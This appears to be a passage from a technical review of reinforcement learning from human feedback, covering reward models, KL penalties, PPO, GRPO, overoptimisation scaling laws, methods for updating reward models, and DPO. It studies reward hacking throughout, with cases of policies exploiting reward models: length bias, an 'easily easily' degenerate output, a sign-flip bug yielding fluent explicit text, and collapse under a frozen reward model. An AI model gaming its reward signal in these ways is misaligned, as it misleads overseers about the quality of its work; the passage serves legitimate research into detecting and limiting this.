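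Even then, they made only one pass over the data, because further passes quickly worsened predictions on held-out comparisons. The Atari reward model of 2017 used each label around 900 times on average. A large pretrained network can probably memorise a comparison much faster, and it needs fewer passes because pretraining has already taught it to process language.

Comparisons still don't determine the zero point of the reward. Stiennon and colleagues shifted the scores so that human-written summaries averaged zero, and Ouyang and colleagues did the same with written demonstrations. The zero point matters less here than in the robot and game systems because each response is scored only once, so a shift changes every response's reward by the same amount, regardless of length.

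### The KL penalty and the reward for each token

The policy does not train on the score alone. Its reward for a response is

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]

where π is the policy, π_ref is the frozen reference and β sets the strength of the penalty. The probability of a response is the product of its token probabilities, so the log of the ratio is a sum with one term per token. Its average over the policy's own responses is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models, measured in nats, the unit for natural logarithms.

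Suppose a response scores 1.5, the log ratios of its tokens add up to 8, and β is 0.05, the value Stiennon and colleagues used. The reward is 1.5 − 0.05 × 8 = 1.1. A sum of 8 means the policy is e⁸, or about 3,000, times as likely as the reference to write this exact response.

PPO needs a reward for every token, so the system charges each token its own share of the penalty and adds the score at the last one. If the response has four tokens, the calculation might look like this:

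| Token | Log ratio | Penalty | Score | Reward | Reward from here to the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | −0.15 | 0 | −0.15 | 1.10 |
| 2 | 1 | −0.05 | 0 | −0.05 | 1.25 |
| 3 | −1 | +0.05 | 0 | 0.05 | 1.30 |
| 4 | 5 | −0.25 | 1.5 | 1.25 | 1.25 |

The third token gets a small bonus because the policy assigns it a lower probability than the reference does. Rewards are not discounted (γ = 1), so the score counts as much for the first token as for the last.

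The critic estimates the last column before the outcome is known. If its estimate at the start was 0.9, the response did 0.2 better than expected, and PPO makes the first token more likely. Stiennon and colleagues used a common variant that reduces the weight of later prediction errors by a factor of 0.95 per token. The critic matters more here than in the robot systems, where the reward model scored each step. A language model's reward model gives one number at the end, so apart from the penalties, only the critic's estimates can indicate which tokens deserve the credit.

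PPO also limits each update by comparing the policy with the slightly older version that generated the responses. Ouyang and colleagues used a limit of 0.2. If a token did better than expected, raising its probability by more than 20 per cent does not improve the objective further. Unlike the KL penalty, which controls the policy's total distance from the reference, this limit controls how fast the policy changes.

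According to Stiennon and colleagues, the penalty keeps the policy trying varied responses and keeps those responses similar to the ones the reward model trained on. In Ziegler and colleagues' style tasks, the penalty was also part of the goal, because the labellers judged only style and the penalty had to keep the text coherent. Without it, a policy trained for positive sentiment wrote strings like "easily easily easily".

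During an overnight run by the same researchers, a bug reversed the sign of the reward but left in place the penalty that pulled the policy towards natural language. Labellers had instructions to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, so the policy learned to write only that, and wrote it fluently. The penalty keeps the policy's text similar to the reference model's but does not ensure that the text is good.

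Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β ended at quite different divergences, so in some experiments they adjusted β during training to reach a target divergence, such as 10 nats for positive sentiment. Ouyang and colleagues, who used a β of 0.02, found that reinforcement learning made the model worse on some public benchmarks, such as reading comprehension. Mixing ordinary next-token training on pretraining text into the PPO updates largely undid the damage, but raising β a hundredfold, to 2.0, did not.

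### What the sequence achieved

On Reddit posts, people preferred summaries from Stiennon and colleagues' 1.3-billion-parameter policy to human-written ones 61 per cent of the time, compared with 43 per cent for a supervised model ten times as large. Part of the gain came from the policies writing longer summaries. With length held equal, the preference for the policies over human-written summaries fell by about 5 percentage points, but people still preferred the 6.7-billion-parameter policy's summaries about 65 per cent of the time.

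Labellers also preferred the responses of the smallest InstructGPT model, with 1.3 billion weights, to those of GPT-3 with 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion weights, they preferred InstructGPT 85 per cent of the time. Some of this gain came from the supervised step, and PPO added to it. People who had provided no training labels had similar preferences, so the policies had not simply learned the tastes of particular labellers.

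### How far a policy can go before it gets worse

Stiennon and colleagues also used an earlier reward model to train policies with progressively weaker KL penalties. As the penalty weakened, people's opinion of the summaries first rose, then fell below what the reward model predicted. Eventually, the model's predictions were negatively correlated with people's preferences. This is reward exploitation, usually called overoptimisation in language models.

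Measuring overoptimization precisely with human labels would be too expensive. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) instead used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion weights to label 100,000 pairs of responses. The researchers held back a tenth of the pairs for testing and used the rest to train smaller "proxy" reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion weights. They then used PPO to train a policy with 1.2 billion weights on a proxy's scores, usually without a KL penalty, and tracked the gold score during training.

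Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the policy and its starting point. In these runs d grew roughly in proportion to the number of training steps. The gold score followed the curve

R(d) = d(α − β log d)

where α and β are fitted constants (this β isn't the penalty strength). Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at d = e^(α/β − 1), where the gold score is β times d. The whole gain is gone at e, or 2.72, times that distance.

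With illustrative values of α = 0.6 and β = 0.2, the gold score peaks at 1.48 when d is 7.4, a divergence of 55 nats, and returns to zero at about 400 nats. If β falls to 0.15, the peak rises to 3.0 and occurs at about 400 nats. A modest reduction in β therefore allows much more training before the gold score declines. Gao and colleagues warn that the formula probably fails near d = 0, where its slope is infinite.

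β fell smoothly as reward models got larger, while α barely changed. Gao and colleagues relate the two constants to different kinds of error. If the proxy's score is the gold score plus random noise, selecting for high scores also selects for noise, so the gain is smaller than predicted but never turns into a loss. They link this effect mainly to α, and attribute the decline in gold score mostly to responses unlike any in the training data, as when a reward model has learned that longer answers are better and the policy keeps making them longer. On this reading, larger reward models are better mainly at scoring unfamiliar text.

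More labels also helped, but the improvement didn't follow a simple formula. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Using four times as many labels raised the gold score substantially, but making four passes over the same labels did not.

Policy size mattered less than one might expect. Policies with 1.2 and 6 billion weights reached their best gold scores at almost the same divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly the same. The larger policy started out better and gained less. This evidence is thin because it covers only two policy sizes.

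Most surprisingly, the KL penalty allowed a higher proxy score at a given divergence but did not improve the gold score, which depended only on the divergence. In these experiments, the penalty did no more for the gold score than stopping training early would have. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend heavily on their training settings.

The gold reward model was a convenient substitute for human labelers, but its labels were perfectly consistent. It also came from the same family of language models as the proxies, so they may have shared some of its blind spots. This setup can't measure errors that people make, such as preferring copied summaries.

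### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

Later work supports the general pattern of a rise followed by a fall. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes it as remarkably consistent across training methods and model sizes, and notes that it can appear during the first pass through the data. It also occurs with direct preference optimisation, which has no separate reward model.

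The effect of the number of labels is now clearer. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the gold-model design with a 70-billion gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion weights. They had up to 300,000 comparisons. They found that the achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the allowed KL divergence. The formula explained between 97 and 99 per cent of the variation in their measurements.

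Their theory treats the problem as choosing the best of many candidates. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses. If the quality of each response is drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, then on average the best of n responses exceeds the mean by at most σ√(2 log n). The labels therefore limit the gain to about σ√(2 log 2M), and a KL budget of K independently limits it to σ√(2K). The smaller limit applies, so K should grow only with the logarithm of M.

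Labels therefore have sharply diminishing returns. Going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises the limit by only about a quarter. A KL setting chosen for a small dataset will therefore be a little too strict for a larger one. The independence assumption is unrealistic because a reward model learns general features of good answers, but the formula's fit to real reward models suggests that the assumption does little harm. Aouad and colleagues either picked the best of N samples or tilted the policy towards higher-scoring responses, rather than training policies with PPO, so the formula still needs testing on policies trained by reinforcement learning.

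The finding about policy size looks less secure. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) uses Pythia, a family of open language models, to compare ordinary KL-penalised training with a version that rewards randomness and has no reference model. Without the reference model, the 2.8-billion-parameter model overoptimised severely at divergences that caused no immediate collapse in the 1- and 6.9-billion-parameter models. A safe divergence for one model may therefore be unsafe for another. KL-penalised training stayed stable, even at a higher learning rate. This doesn't directly contradict Gao and colleagues, who compared the penalty with PPO alone, but it is a good practical reason to keep the reference model.

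*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) extends this kind of measurement to reward models that generate text as part of their judgement. It plots gold scores against divergence for several sizes of policy and reward model, but explicitly offers no fitted law for the divergence.

### Dropping the critic

PPO's critic adds another large network to train, and it has to learn to predict a single score from unfinished text. Researchers at DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, removed it in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The policy writes a group of responses to the same prompt, and the group's average score replaces the critic's estimate. In the basic version, the advantage of response i, which measures how much better it did than expected, is

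Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

If four responses score 1.5, 0.5, 0.5 and −0.5, the mean is 0.5, the standard deviation is 0.71, and the advantages are 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. Every token in a response gets the same advantage. The KL penalty becomes a separate term in the loss instead of part of the reward, and PPO's limit on the size of each update remains.

The memory GRPO saves by dropping the critic depends on the critic's size. In InstructGPT's largest run, the critic had only 6 billion of the 362 billion weights, but a critic as large as the policy takes up much more memory because it also has to be trained. Without a critic, GRPO needs extra responses to each prompt, and it no longer estimates which tokens deserve more credit, so a brilliant step and an irrelevant one in the same response get equal credit.

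Dividing by the standard deviation also removes the effect of the reward's scale within a group. If the four scores were 0.515, 0.505, 0.505 and 0.495, the advantages would be exactly the same. GRPO therefore needs no careful reward normalisation, but it gives a small difference that may be noise as much weight as a large one.

### Where learned reward models remain

GRPO works with any score, including one from a program that checks a maths answer or runs code against tests. DeepSeek reports that it used rule-based scores like these for maths, code and logic when training R1, a reasoning model released in 2025. It avoided neural reward models for those tasks because a policy can exploit them during long training. DeepSeek still used learned reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness, which no program can check. It added these preference rewards only for the last 400 of the 1,700 steps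 in the final stage, after finding that longer use led to reward hacking.

Alibaba's technical report on its Qwen3 models (2025) describes a similar division. Rules score tasks with a clear format or answer, a language model grades some responses against a reference answer, and a reward model trained on human preferences scores responses to open-ended tasks. In both cases, the learned reward model is still used for the kind of task Christiano and colleagues wanted it for in 2017, where people can judge the result but cannot write down a formula for it.

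### Does a more accurate reward model train a better policy?

The usual test of a reward model is its accuracy, the share of held-out comparisons in which it gives the preferred response the higher score. InstructGPT's reward model reached 72.4 per cent on comparisons by the labellers who supplied its training data and 69.6 per cent on those by other labellers. Since the labellers agreed with each other only 72.6 per cent of the time, accuracy had little room to improve. Many researchers also object that accuracy is a weak predictor of how well the resulting policy will perform.

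Accuracy counts rare mistakes as rare, but a policy can make them common. Ziegler and colleagues give the best possible policy for a KL-penalised reward:

π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β)

Suppose one in a thousand of the reference policy's responses has a flaw that the reward model mistakenly rewards, scoring these responses 1 and all others 0. Only about 0.2 per cent of random pairs contain a flawed response, so the error barely lowers the reward model's accuracy. But with β = 0.05, the formula multiplies the relative probability of flawed responses by e²⁰, about 485 million, so the optimal policy produces almost only flawed responses. The penalty is too small to prevent this. Producing only flawed responses adds 6.9 nats of KL divergence, a penalty of 0.35, but raises the reward by about 1. With β = 0.2, only about 13 per cent of the optimal policy's responses would be flawed.

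The reward model of Stiennon and colleagues had a bias towards longer summaries that a policy could exploit. Labellers made small edits to improve summaries, and the 6.7-billion-parameter reward model preferred the edited version 82.8 per cent of the time, close to the 84.1 per cent for a separate group of people. When the edits made the summary shorter, the model preferred the edited version only 62.6 per cent of the time, compared with 76.4 per cent for people.

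A reward model that ranks every response correctly can still train a policy slowly if it gives nearly equal scores to the responses that the policy usually writes, as Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* In their experiments, less accurate reward models with more widely spread scores sometimes trained better policies. The best reward model for one policy could also be a poor one for another. GRPO's rescaling should reduce the problem of nearly equal scores, but it also magnifies any noise in them.

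It is reasonable to judge reward models by their accuracy, or at least by the closely related loss on held-out comparisons. Gao and colleagues suspected that two reward models with the same held-out loss would withstand optimisation equally well, whether that loss came from model size or from more data, and they found what they call weak support for this. In their experiments, all the reward models learned from the same kind of labels and were used to train policies with the same starting point. Held-out loss is probably a fair guide under those conditions, but a poor one for comparing reward models from different developers.

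For a final choice, there is no good substitute for training a policy and having people judge its responses. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends using judgements that were not used in training and including prompts designed to provoke failures. Comparing the reward model's scores with those judgements at several points during the run would also show when the policy has started to exploit the reward model.

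## Language models: updating the reward model as the policy changes

As a policy trains, its responses drift away from those that people compared. The statistical review *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) warns that a frozen reward model may not stay accurate on the new responses. A KL penalty limits the drift. The other option is to keep updating the reward model, as both Atari systems did.

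Researchers have tried at least four sources of training signal for these updates.

| Training signal | Reward model updates | Policy updates |
|---|---|---|
| New human comparisons | a new model about once a week | a new policy about once a week |
| Old comparisons with new weights | after every 100,000 responses from the policy | PPO updates throughout |
| The policy's answers before and after an update | once between two rounds of policy training | two rounds |
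| Maths answers checked by a program | every training step | every training step |

### New comparisons every week

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how the AI company Anthropic trained chat assistants. Crowdworkers talked to the models, most of which had 52 billion weights, and chose the more helpful of two responses at each turn.

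The helpfulness data came in three batches. The first had 44,000 comparisons of responses from a model that had not yet been trained on preferences. The second had 52,000 comparisons of responses that a reward model trained on the first batch had scored highest, usually out of 16 candidates. The third had 22,000 comparisons of responses from policies trained with reinforcement learning, and was collected over about five weeks.

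During those weeks, the researchers repeatedly added the latest comparisons to the old ones, trained new reward models on the mixture, and used those reward models to train new policies. The crowdworkers then talked to the new policies. Reinforcement learning tends to make a policy's responses less varied, so the researchers used several policies at once to keep the data diverse.

The KL penalty had very little effect in this system, and Bai and colleagues thought it might be unnecessary. Its coefficient was 0.001, a fiftieth of the value Stiennon and colleagues had used, so a divergence of 100 nats lowered the reward by only 0.1 points. The policy's quality therefore depended heavily on the reward model staying accurate.

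The reward model's accuracy fell as responses got better. The final reward model, trained on all three batches, correctly predicted 74 per cent of held-out comparisons from the first batch, 70 per cent from the second and 67 per cent from the third. In another test, Bai and colleagues kept only pairs in which both responses scored above a threshold, and accuracy dropped as they raised the threshold.

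They give three possible reasons for the drop in accuracy: good responses may be harder to tell apart, the training data contains few of them, and two high scores tend to be close together. More data would mainly help with the second. Even a perfect reward model would be less accurate on close pairs, because people's choices between them are less predictable. The drop is therefore not clear evidence that the reward model is faulty.

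A better test used two reward models, each trained on half of the data from the first two batches. The policy trained on one model's scores, and the other model scored the same responses. The scores agreed until about 150,000 training samples, after which the first reward model gave higher scores than the second. Larger reward models were more robust. The test probably understates the problem, since two models trained on similar data can share faults.

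Crowdworkers clearly preferred the weekly updated policies to policies trained on the first two batches alone. But the updated policies were also trained on about 20 per cent more data and with better settings. Bai and colleagues therefore compared two policies trained with identical settings, one on the 44,000 comparisons from the first batch and the other on about 15,000 from each of the three batches. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second policy, so the gain did not come only from having more labels.

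This experiment is good evidence that comparisons of better responses are more useful. It doesn't isolate the effect of the weekly updates, because a third of the mixed data came from the second batch, which involved no reinforcement learning. Bai and colleagues also acknowledge that the crowdworkers probably got better at the job during the project, which would make later labels more useful whichever model wrote the responses.

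The harmlessness data contained few examples of a thoughtful reply to a harmful request, because crowdworkers tried to provoke harmful answers and always picked the more harmful one. With few such examples, early policies reached harmlessness scores near the top of the range in the reward model's data, and many gave the same exaggerated replies to sensitive questions, such as recommending therapy whenever a user expressed any displeasure. The weekly batch contained no harmlessness comparisons, so it could not supply the missing examples.

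### Giving old comparisons new weights

Collecting labels every week is expensive. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) instead retrains the reward model on the original comparisons, giving more weight to the responses that the current policy is likely to generate.

Let π₁ be the supervised model that wrote the original responses and π the current policy. The probability that the dataset contains prompt x with response y₁ preferred to response y₂ is proportional to

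P(x) · π₁(y₁|x) · π₁(y₂|x) · P(y₁ over y₂)

If the current policy had written both responses, π would replace π₁. The prompts would be the same, and people would judge any given pair in the same way. Dividing the new probability by the old one therefore cancels the first and last factors and leaves the weight

w = [π(y₁|x) / π₁(y₁|x)] · [π(y₂|x) / π₁(y₂|x)]

Multiplying each comparison's loss by w makes the average loss over the old data equal, in expectation, to the average loss over comparisons of the current policy's responses.

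Suppose the supervised model gives a short response to a prompt two-thirds of the time and a long one one-third of the time, and training reverses these proportions. Short responses are now half as likely and long ones twice as likely. A pair of short responses gets a weight of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, a mixed pair 0.5 × 2 = 1, and a pair of long responses 2 × 2 = 4.

| Pair | Share of the old data | Weight | Share after weighting |
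|---|---|---|---|
| Two short responses | 4/9 | 0.25 | 1/9 |
| One of each | 4/9 | 1 | 4/9 |
| Two long responses | 1/9 | 4 | 4/9 |

Suppose people prefer the longer of two short responses and the shorter of two long ones, and split evenly on mixed pairs. A reward model that can only reward or penalise length learns from the unweighted data that longer is better. With the weights, it learns that shorter is better, which is correct for a policy that mostly writes long responses. A more flexible reward model could represent both patterns and, with enough labels, would not need the weights. Ackermann and colleagues' argument therefore depends on the reward model being unable to match human judgement everywhere.

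The weights also make the data less informative, because a few comparisons dominate. A common rule of thumb estimates the equivalent number of unweighted comparisons by dividing the actual number by the average squared weight. In the example that average is 2.25, so 1,000 weighted comparisons are equivalent to about 444 unweighted ones. If each response involved ten independent choices like this one, the average squared weight would be 2.25¹⁰, or about 3,300, and the 278,496 comparisons in the experiments would be equivalent to only about 84.

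Ackermann and colleagues prove a bound on the reward model's error that grows in proportion to the largest weight. If the largest weight doubles, it takes four times as many labels to keep the part of the bound that depends directly on the number of labels from growing. The method is therefore least reliable when the policy has changed most and the correction is most needed.

The language-model experiments reduced this problem by flattening the weights. Each weight was first limited to at most 10, by mixing a tenth of the current policy's distribution into the denominator, and then raised to the power 0.001. The largest possible weight is then 10 to the power 0.001, or 1.0023, but weights can fall further below 1. If the current policy is e²⁰⁰ times less likely than the supervised model to produce a pair, the pair's weight is about 0.82. The method therefore slightly reduces the influence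 of pairs that the current policy is far less likely to produce than the supervised model, and barely increases the influence of any others.

In each round, PPO trains the policy on 100,000 responses. The system then retrains the reward model with new weights, resets the critic, and makes the current policy the new reference for the KL penalty. An 8-billion-parameter reward model was used both to label the data and to evaluate the results. On Reddit summaries, a 1-billion-parameter policy beat the reference summaries 62.9 per cent of the time with ordinary PPO and 73.6 per cent after three rounds of this method, averaged over three runs. On chatbot prompts, the best gain in a single run was about four percentage points. The method increased training time by about 19 per cent.

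It is less clear that the weights caused the improvement. Ackermann and colleagues also tested parts of the method separately on summaries, running each test once.

| Training | Win rate |
|---|---|
| PPO | 59.6% |
| PPO with a reset critic | 60.0% |
| PPO with a moving KL reference | 67.5% |
| Full method, two rounds | 68.6% |
| Full method, three rounds | 71.7% |

Moving the KL reference while keeping the original reward model produced 7.9 of the 9.0 points gained in two rounds. The remaining 1.1 points are smaller than the usual variation between runs. The weights may have contributed more over three rounds, but none of these tests included a reward model retrained with equal weights, so they don't isolate the weights' effect.

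Some of the same researchers later proposed an explanation for the effect of moving the reference. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) reports that resetting the reference leads the policy to flatter regions, where small changes in its weights affect the objective less, and that the reward model is more accurate there. If so, much of the 2025 gain may have come from keeping the policy where the old reward model was still accurate.

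Another recent method also leaves the reward model unchanged. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reweights responses in the policy update according to how robust the sign of each response's advantage is. It reports that this prevents reward hacking and improves the true reward.

### Treating the updated policy's answers as better

Shi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models*, create new comparisons without asking anyone to judge the answers. They assume that the policy gives better answers after it has been trained to score higher with the reward model than it did before.

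They present the method as a form of expectation-maximisation, a statistical technique that alternates between estimating a hidden quantity and fitting a model to that estimate. Here, the hidden quantity is the ideal distribution of responses. The expectation step updates the policy, and the maximisation step updates the reward model. One cycle works as follows.

1. The policy writes five responses to each prompt, and the reward model scores them.
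2. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy on pairs of high- and low-scoring responses.
3. The old and new policies answer a separate set of prompts, and the program labels each new answer as preferred to the old one.
4. The reward model starts again from its original weights and trains on these pairs, mixed with earlier pairs that the original reward model had labelled.

Before step 4, the program removes a pair if the current reward model scores the new answer more than one standard deviation below the old one. With a standard deviation of 2, it would keep a pair in which the new answer scores 3 and the old one 4, but remove it if the old one scored 6. The pairs that narrowly contradict the reward model matter most, because they can change its ranking. The other remaining pairs mainly make it more confident in a ranking it already has.

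The main experiment used 8-billion-parameter models and split about 60,000 prompts among two policy updates and one reward model update. On AlpacaEval-2, where GPT-4 compares a model's responses with those of a strong reference model, the length-adjusted win rate rose from 23.1 to 54.1 per cent. Three rounds of DPO with a fixed reward model reached only 47.2 per cent, even though they used all the prompts for policy training.

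The reward model improved less evenly. After two updates, its average accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, rose from 84.7 to 87.0 per cent. Accuracy on reasoning rose by 9.3 points, the changes in the two chat categories cancelled each other out, and accuracy on safety stayed the same. Shi and colleagues attribute this to the starting policy being better at reasoning, which gave the reward model better pairs to learn from.

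They also tested the updated reward models on a different policy. Mistral-7B reached 42.0 per cent on AlpacaEval-2 when trained with the original reward model, and 46.8 per cent with the version from the second update. This is encouraging, because the frozen reward models in Atari and HalfCheetah often failed when a new policy trained on them. However, Mistral trained for only one round, so the test applied much less optimisation pressure than those experiments.

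The assumption that newer answers are better eventually failed. Shi and colleagues split 40,000 prompts into four parts and updated the policy four times. After each update, they used the reward model to compare the new policy's answers with the previous policy's.

| Policy update | Reward model prefers the new answer | AlpacaEval-2 win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63.5% | 34.7% |
| 2 | 67.3% | 41.0% |
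| 3 | 65.1% | 44.9% |
| 4 | 57.7% | 40.3% |

At the fourth update, the reward model still rated the new policy as better, but the benchmark result fell by 4.6 points. Labelling the new answers as better would probably have trained the reward model to score worse answers higher. Shi and colleagues avoid this by stopping when the reward model rates fewer than 60 per cent of the new answers as better. The rule worked here, but it depends on that percentage falling when improvement slows, and a policy that exploited the reward model effectively could stay well above 60 per cent.

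Labelling every new answer as better than the old one produces many wrong labels, even when the new policy is better on average. If 63.5 per cent of the answers improved in the first update, as the reward model estimated, more than a third of these labels would be wrong. Filtering removes some of these errors, and others may average out if the new answers are better in some consistent way.

The paper also proves that the method improves steadily, but the proof assumes that the automatic labels are unbiased, which is the point in doubt. The proof also measures improvement by the reward model's average score for ideal responses, and adding the same number to every score would raise that average without making the reward model any better.

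### Updating both models in every training step

*Cooper* (Hong, Yan and colleagues, 2025) updates the policy and the reward model together on maths problems with known answers. The labels come from checking responses against those answers, so they contain no information about human preferences.

The reward model has 1.5 billion weights. It takes in the question, a reference answer and the policy's response, and estimates the probability that the response is correct. Because the reference answer is provided, the model only has to check whether the two answers match, rather than solve the problem. It judged 89.4 per cent of responses correctly on a maths benchmark, whereas ordinary reward models without the reference scored between 47 and 53 per cent.

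Each training step has two stages. In the first, the policy generates 16 responses to each question, the reward model scores them, and GRPO updates the policy.

In the second stage, the system builds a pair of responses for each question and trains the reward model on these pairs with the Bradley-Terry loss. It picks the positive example at random from the responses in the group that Math-Verify, a rule-based program, accepts as correct. A language model creates the negative example by rewriting the positive one so that it ends in a wrong answer. If Math-Verify doesn't reject the rewritten response, the system tries again. It skips questions for which it can't build a pair.

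Math-Verify suits the first task because it rarely accepts a wrong answer. In a test, 345 of the 360 responses it accepted (96 per cent) were correct. Its rejections are less reliable, and 204 of the 738 responses it rejected were correct. It often failed to recognise an answer in an unusual format. This is probably a good reason to create wrong answers deliberately rather than use the policy's rejected responses. The 96 per cent figure still overstates the reliability of the final check on the rewritten answers.

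Hong and colleagues compared Cooper with GRPO using rewards from either Math-Verify or a frozen copy of the reward model. The table gives the average accuracy over five maths benchmarks, calculated from the results for each benchmark.

| Reward | Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion weights | Llama 3.2, 1 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 54.6% | 38.5% |
| Math-Verify alone | 57.5% | 42.2% |
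| Frozen reward model | 29.2% | 24.8% |
| Cooper | 58.0% | 42.7% |

(The paper prints an average of 38.91 for Qwen with the frozen reward model, which doesn't match the five results beside it.)

Training against the frozen reward model left both policies much worse than before. Qwen's accuracy on one benchmark collapsed after about 120 steps while the predicted reward rose to nearly 1.0, a clear sign of reward exploitation. Under Cooper, the average predicted reward stayed around 0.5 and accuracy kept improving.

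Cooper's reward model stayed at about 89.7 per cent accuracy on the benchmark throughout training, so the updates hardly changed its accuracy on ordinary responses. They made the model harder to exploit, which benchmark accuracy does not measure.

The results don't show which part of the second stage prevents exploitation. The positive examples come from the current policy, but the negative ones are rewritten correct solutions, so they may be very different from the responses that the frozen model wrongly scored highly. Training repeatedly on pairs that differ mainly in the final answer may make the reward model's score depend more on that answer. Constant small changes to the reward could also make an exploit harder to learn, as may have happened in Atari.

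Cooper outperforms Math-Verify alone by only about half a percentage point, so for maths problems, using the rule directly is simpler and works almost as well. Joint updates would be more valuable on tasks where a program can confirm some good responses but can't score most others. Hong and colleagues did not test such a task.

### Labels that repeat the reward model's errors

Training the reward model on the policy's own outputs can strengthen an error that both models already share. Suppose the reward model overrates answers that sound confident. The policy learns to write them, so its new responses sound more confident than its old ones. If the system then labels the new responses as better, the reward model learns to overrate confidence even more.

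The people in Bai and colleagues' weekly loop can break this cycle only if they notice the error. They often preferred responses with broken web links, because the researchers did not expect them to check facts carefully. Collecting more comparisons from the same people would probably reinforce this preference. They also agreed with the Anthropic researchers only about 63 per cent of the time.

Reweighting creates no new labels, so it can't add new labelling errors, but it also can't correct the reward model on kinds of responses that nobody compared. Ackermann and colleagues tested an earlier method that does label the policy's own outputs. It generates ten responses to a prompt and groups those with the same meaning. If the largest group has at least four responses, the method treats the policy's most common answer as the best one, taking the preferred response from that group and the rejected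 response from another.

This method did worse than ordinary PPO in three of four comparisons. On summaries, its win rate was 57.1 per cent with the 1-billion-parameter policy, compared with 62.9 per cent for PPO, and 72.8 per cent with a 1.5-billion-parameter policy, compared with 80.5 per cent for PPO. Ackermann and colleagues wrote their own version of the method because they found no public code, so the original might do better. Still, the results suggest that frequent answers are not reliably good.

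Shi and colleagues, who used GPT-4 as an outside judge, report results more favourable to automatic labels. When they trained the reward model only on pairs that the original reward model had labelled, the policy scored 6.3 points lower on AlpacaEval-2 than with the mixed data. Comparing old and new answers therefore seems to add something that the reward model's own labels lack. But the decline at the fourth policy update shows how this source of labels can go wrong, and only the outside benchmark revealed that decline.

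Cooper is better protected because Math-Verify doesn't use either model to judge whether a response is correct. If the policy produces a wrong response that the reward model scores highly, that response will rarely become a positive example.

*The Flip Side of RLHF* tests self-labelling most directly, with a method called SAVE. SAVE updates the reward model and the policy in every training step, using only the reward model's own outputs to label responses. The reward model has a second output, called the anchor, which predicts the average score of the policy's responses to a prompt. SAVE treats responses that score above the anchor as good and those below it as bad, leaves out those close to it, and trains the reward model to move the two groups' scores further apart. It then rescores the responses and updates the policy.

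Suppose the anchor is 1.0 and a flawed response scores 2.0 because the reward model overrates it. If no other response in the group scores above the anchor, the loss for this response is −log σ(2.0 − 1.0). The update then raises its score further, with a gradient of magnitude 0.269, whereas a human label would lower it. The paper argues that policy training helps the reward model by producing responses that expose its weaknesses. It may, but exposing a weakness doesn't correct it when the label comes from the same faulty score.

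SAVE nevertheless raised the reward model's average accuracy on six benchmarks from 76.0 to 77.3 per cent, with gains on all six. A policy trained with the improved reward model won 54.2 per cent of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2, up from 51.7 per cent. The benchmark labels don't come from the reward model, so the accuracy gain reflects more than closer agreement with its own earlier predictions. Most of its confident predictions are probably correct, and strengthening them may improve its accuracy on similar cases. This would not correct its confident errors, which are the ones a policy is most likely to exploit.

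*Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) describes repeated reward learning as a game. The reward model fits all the human data collected so far, and the policy is then trained to find the behaviour that the model scores highest. Ideally, the reward model would be trained to reduce its error on that behaviour. But the error depends on the true reward, which is unknown, so the paper concludes that the game needs human feedback.

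When a system labels its own data, people could still check it after each policy update by comparing a few hundred answers from the old and new policies. With 400 comparisons, the standard error of the win rate would be about 2.5 percentage points, small enough to detect a clear decline before the new answers became training data for the reward model.

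## Using one network as both policy and reward model

The systems described so far give the reward model its own weights, even when it trains alongside the policy. Two 2023 papers argue that a separate reward model is unnecessary because a policy or a critic already implies a reward. Other researchers keep an explicit scoring step but use the policy network for it.

### The reward implied by a policy

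Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the usual objective for language models, which is the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from a reference model. For a prompt x, the best policy is

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) over all possible responses. Dividing by Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. To check that no policy does better, solve this formula for r and substitute the result into the objective. For any policy π, the objective becomes

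β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term doesn't depend on π, and the divergence in the second is zero only when π equals π*.

Nobody can compute Z(x) for a real language model, because the sum covers every possible text. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) gets around this. Taking logarithms of the first formula and rearranging gives

r(x, y) = β log [π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

The last term depends on the prompt but not on the response. Both responses in a comparison answer the same prompt, so both rewards contain the same β log Z(x), and it cancels when the Bradley-Terry formula subtracts one reward from the other. The remaining part is the implicit reward, which DPO computes from the policy in training:

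r̂(x, y) = β log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]

If a person prefers y₁ to y₂, the loss is −log σ(r̂(x, y₁) − r̂(x, y₂)). This is the ordinary reward-model loss, but its gradient changes the policy's weights.

Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, A and B, with rewards of 1 and 0, and β is 0.5. If the reference model gives A a probability of 0.25, then Z is 0.25e² + 0.75, or 2.597.

| | A | B |
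|---|---|---|
| Reward | 1 | 0 |
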